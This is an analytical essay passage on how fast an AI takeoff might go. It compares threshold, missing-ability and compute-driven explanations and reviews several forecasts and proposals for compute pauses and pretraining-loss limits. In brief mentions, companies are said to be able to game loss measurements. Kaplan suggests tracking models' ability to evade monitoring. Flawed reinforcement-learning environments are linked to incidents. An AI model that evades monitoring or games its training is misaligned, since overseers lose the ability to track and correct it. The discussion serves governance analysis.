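It would help most if OpenAI published the training compute of its 13 models. If the newer models lie on the same curve of loss against compute as the older ones, OpenAI mainly used more chips. If they lie well below it, the training recipe improved, and OpenAI's research records could then show when someone first found each improvement. Improvements that came mostly from ideas people had in 2024 would support gw, while improvements that mostly came from ideas AI agents found and tested in 2026 would support the feedback loop.

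Records can't show how quickly people would have found the same improvements without AI. To find out, a company would have to give similar research projects and equal amounts of compute to teams with and without its best models, then compare their progress. The teams without those models might fall far behind, which would slow the company's research. But even a few weeks of the experiment would provide better evidence about the 80 percent estimate than employees' impressions of their own productivity.

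## What each explanation implies for the speed and pattern of takeoff

If we knew which driver would matter most near human-level AI, we could predict much about takeoff. The table gives the most likely consequences of each driver, though all have exceptions.

| Question | Threshold | Enabling ability | Environmental change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast would takeoff go? | About a year if the threshold is steep and most work shares it, otherwise several years | Possibly months, if the other skills are already strong | As fast as compute, data and tasks can grow, or faster after an overhang |
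| What warning would come first? | Occasional early successes, but no known date | Little from test scores, some from workarounds and weak prototypes | Spending, chip orders and new data centers |
| Could one developer pull far ahead? | Yes, if it crosses first and progress then speeds up | Yes, while it keeps the technique secret | Only with far more chips, data or tasks than its rivals |
| What would a limit on compute do? | Prevent the jump, if the limit is low enough | Slow the search for the ability, while unused compute builds up | Slow progress, then release a backlog when the limit ends |

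### How fast takeoff would go

If a threshold drives takeoff, the speed depends on how steep the threshold is and how fast effective compute grows. In the steep model from earlier, an AI system goes from completing 5 percent of a set of tasks to 95 percent while effective compute grows about tenfold. At elevenfold growth a year, that takes about eleven months, compared with more than five years in the gentle model.

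But takeoff covers many kinds of work, which may have different thresholds. If the thresholds for programming, law, management and other work are spread over a 10,000-fold range of effective compute, AI could cross each one suddenly and still need about four years to cross them all. A fast takeoff therefore requires either a threshold that most work shares or one in AI research, because crossing that one speeds up progress toward the others.

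An enabling ability could have its effect sooner, because a developer can add a new technique to its next model. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a new leading model takes about three months to train, and post-training takes much less. Researchers disagree about whether the first version of the ability would be good enough to matter. Reasoning, the best recent example, took three releases and about eleven months to produce its full gain over GPT-4o.

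Environmental change is usually slower, because chip factories take years to build. A developer can speed up for a while by taking a larger share of the chips that already exist. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) gives this reallocation a central role in takeoffs that last less than a year.

### What warning would come first

People can sometimes see a threshold coming if they record rare successes, but they may have little time to react. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models an 18-month takeoff in which better AI speeds up AI research. On a capability scale from 0 to 1, the leader reaches 0.5 after about 15 months, so a government that waited for the halfway point would have about three months left. The scale and the 18 months are assumptions, but waiting for the halfway point leaves little time to act on any path that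 speeds up this much. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares such waiting to ignoring early humans until they were halfway to the Moon, when the rest of the trip would take two days.

Takeoff would come with less warning if it depends on a missing ability, because overall performance can stay flat while the other skills improve. Developers could look for hidden progress by supplying the ability another way, such as by keeping notes for an AI system with poor memory, but this only works for abilities that someone has thought of and can imitate.

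Compute is the easiest driver to track, since data centers need land, power and billions of dollars. Outsiders have a harder time seeing which tasks a company trains its models on and how it divides its chips between customers and research.

Economic statistics would probably show a takeoff late under all three explanations. Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. But companies would need about ten years to go from using AI in 20 percent of economic tasks to using it in more than 95 percent, even if the AI reliably did what people wanted.

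### Whether one developer could pull far ahead

When progress speeds up, a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability. The follower in Gan's model starts six months behind, a gap of about 0.06 on the capability scale. If it stays exactly six months behind, it will be at about 0.29 when the leader reaches 1, and the capability gap will have grown roughly twelvefold.

Copying makes such a gap harder to keep. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from imitating their models and using their algorithms. Gan fitted the model to similar figures and found that copying would account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly,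 but the follower's reliance on copying explains why a halted leader could stay ahead for longer than its original lead.

If an enabling ability drives takeoff, the first developer's lead lasts until rivals find or steal the technique. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that any of a dozen factors could be the last one a laboratory needs to pull ahead of the rest. Judging by reasoning models, the lead would probably be short, since DeepSeek published a competitor to o1 within about four months. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from able to keep their secrets from a determined government. But even a four-month lead could be decisive if the ability lets AI do most AI research.

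This disagreement is older than today's models. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes one school, based at Open Philanthropy, that expected a gradual takeoff with several leading developers. Another, based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected a sudden takeoff with one winner. The MIRI school thought someone might develop a new kind of AI that worked much better than deep learning, in which case a lead in compute would matter little.

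If a changing environment drives takeoff, whoever controls the scarcest input takes the lead. Suppliers also become powerful, because a chipmaker can sell to several competitors.

### What a pause or a limit on compute would do

The case for limiting compute is strongest if algorithms also improve mainly because of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes this and derives that the growth of time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's compute projection, in which growth slows, AI that can complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown. The model assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, so it can't show whether a compute limit would prevent one.

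A pause in training also leaves an overhang if companies keep buying chips. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), compute doubles every six months. After a one-year pause, a laboratory has four times as many chips and can repeat the original 18-month takeoff with one eighth of its compute instead of half. If it still devotes half to research, progress starts twice as fast, and Gan's equations imply that takeoff lasts about 11 months. The pause would then delay the end of takeoff by only about five months. People would still gain a year to prepare, but would have less time to react once progress resumed.

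Growing compute also makes a pause harder to enforce. Gan calculates that a rival who secretly resumed work would at first need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but after two years would need only 5.7 months.

A limit on compute would prevent a threshold effect if it kept developers below the threshold, but nobody knows where the threshold is. If takeoff instead depends on a missing ability, researchers could keep looking for it while the limit was in place. They might look more slowly, since testing large algorithmic advances has taken a lot of compute. If they found it, though, they would have a large stock of idle chips to use it on. The AI Futures Project worries that such a stock could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement collapses, and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in response.

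One of the project's proposals would instead act on the feedback loop, by barring companies from using an AI for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. Compared with a fixed cap on research compute, this would allow faster progress at first and slow it more at high capability levels, where the project thinks extra time is most valuable.

### Three forecasts and what they leave out

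Davidson's 2023 forecast estimates the length of takeoff from how much effective compute must increase and how fast it grows. The median estimate is three years, and a 10,000-fold increase in that time requires growth averaging about 22-fold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably be at least fivefold a year, in which case the increase would take almost six years, and could be 100-fold, in which case it would take two.

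Growth speeds up in this model because investors spend more once they see what AI is worth, and because AI does more of the research. Davidson expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it could do a fifth of cognitive work. In simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

Davidson gave a 10 percent chance to a takeoff of less than three months and a 20 percent chance to one of more than ten years. The forecast combines growing inputs with a feedback loop but leaves out the possibility that AI lacks an ability that more compute can't supply. Astral Codex Ten notes that the report mostly assumes away MIRI's concerns. The report also ranks AI systems on a single scale, although Davidson acknowledged that AI could do 20 percent of work by methods that would never get it to 100 percent.

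Forethought's forecast divides the feedback loop into three, which differ in how long each round takes and how far they can go.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | Months to train a model | About 50% | About 10¹²-fold |
| AI designs better chips | Many months to introduce and produce them | About 65% | About 10⁶-fold |
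| AI and robots build more chips | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Doubling the research that goes into chips has historically led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, a much better return than most estimates suggest for software. Robots that can build everything in a chip factory could also double their own number. Forethought therefore thinks all three loops together have about a 90 percent chance of producing acceleration, leaving aside regulation and conflict. The software loop has the most room to grow, but this is also a rough guess. Davidson and Houlden estimate its limit at 10⁶- to 10¹⁶-fold, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

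Who leads depends on which feedback loops takeoff requires. If software alone were enough, the United States would have an advantage, and power would be concentrated among the owners of chips and algorithms. If better chip design were also needed, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would be involved too. If takeoff required many new factories, countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states, could play a larger part.

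These loops could also produce an uneven takeoff. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows and speeds up again years later as chips improve. Forethought assumes that gains in effective compute will keep increasing ability at the past rate, so its forecast omits both sudden jumps in ability at a threshold and skills that no amount of compute would produce.

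The AI Futures Project has used 1.5 years, only "for the sake of example", as the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Its latest forecast is faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that 2027 will bring AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. If both happen in 2027, less than a year will separate them. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

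Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4 percent. If the recent pace continues without accelerating further, the superhuman researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. The forecast for this first milestone therefore depends on METR's measurement and on the trend continuing, but not on an intelligence explosion.

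Such forecasts can change substantially within a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the project's December update, predicts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's earlier forecast did, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI research may be speeding up but disputes that it follows that AI will become expert in everything. AI may need data from other fields that faster AI research can't supply, and METR's study provides no evidence about this. Tadepalli also thinks that more compute for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. If so, the feedback loop is weaker than the forecast assumes.

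ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much one slow skill could matter. The skill is judging whether a better test result means that a model is really more useful, which is hard to train because nobody can quickly check the answer. If AI improves at this as fast as at other research judgment, ronbodkin's version of the model predicts AI that beats top experts in June 2027. If it improves one sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The original forecast leaves out this kind of missing ability. Both versions also fix the growth of compute in advance, so they leave out any environmental change from AI progress that attracts more chips.

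### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower loss for at least a few months.

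They worry that this would create an algorithmic overhang. Suppose the freeze lasts a year and researchers make training algorithms three times as efficient during it. When the limit ends, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute. The earlier estimate was that a 2.7-fold software gain adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a threefold gain would add about 7 points, or five months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. The company could get the whole gain in its next training run.

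The company would probably also have more chips by then. If its training compute could have grown fourfold during the year, effective compute would rise twelvefold, about as much as in a normal year, which would put the company back on its old trend. The real overhang might be smaller, because some algorithms work best in large training runs, and researchers couldn't have tested them at that scale during the freeze.

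The limit would also not affect other kinds of progress. If the leading companies' models resemble the open ones that Ivanov studied, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent of the old pace. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone.

Kaplan objects that a cap on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behavior. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's response, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In some cases, the cap would also stop a less capable model before a more capable one, such as GPT-4.5 before o3.

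Companies could also make their losses look worse without weakening their models. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that even honest figures need adjusting. Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared test set.

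Larsen and colleagues still favor the limit. An overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress afterward outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and developers might lift the limit gradually or keep it. Nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, companies that move chips from research to customers can move them back. Developers could also improve a first standard and add limits on post-training later. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, because less unused progress would build up.

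These are good reasons if ability rises smoothly with effective compute, but near a threshold, how the limit ends matters more. In the steep model, a threefold rise in effective compute would take a system that completes 19 percent of a set of tasks when the freeze begins to 81 percent, but one that starts at 0.25 percent would reach only 4 percent. If developers released the threefold gain in four equal steps, the first system would go from 19 to 33, 50, 67 and then 81 percent, and people could stop after any step that caused trouble. A limit just above 0.70 might keep models from reaching the new abilities that Pachocki expects, but that level is a guess from past trends.

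If a missing ability holds AI back, the same threefold rise might do very little. An assistant that codes very well but has a poor memory would become slightly better at coding and remain a poor colleague. The greater danger would come during the freeze, because someone could find a way to give models a lasting memory without lowering their pretraining loss. A limit at GPT-4o's loss, for example, would not have prevented the gains from reasoning. Developers would also have to measure finished models to catch such a jump. Kaplan proposes tracking their overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.
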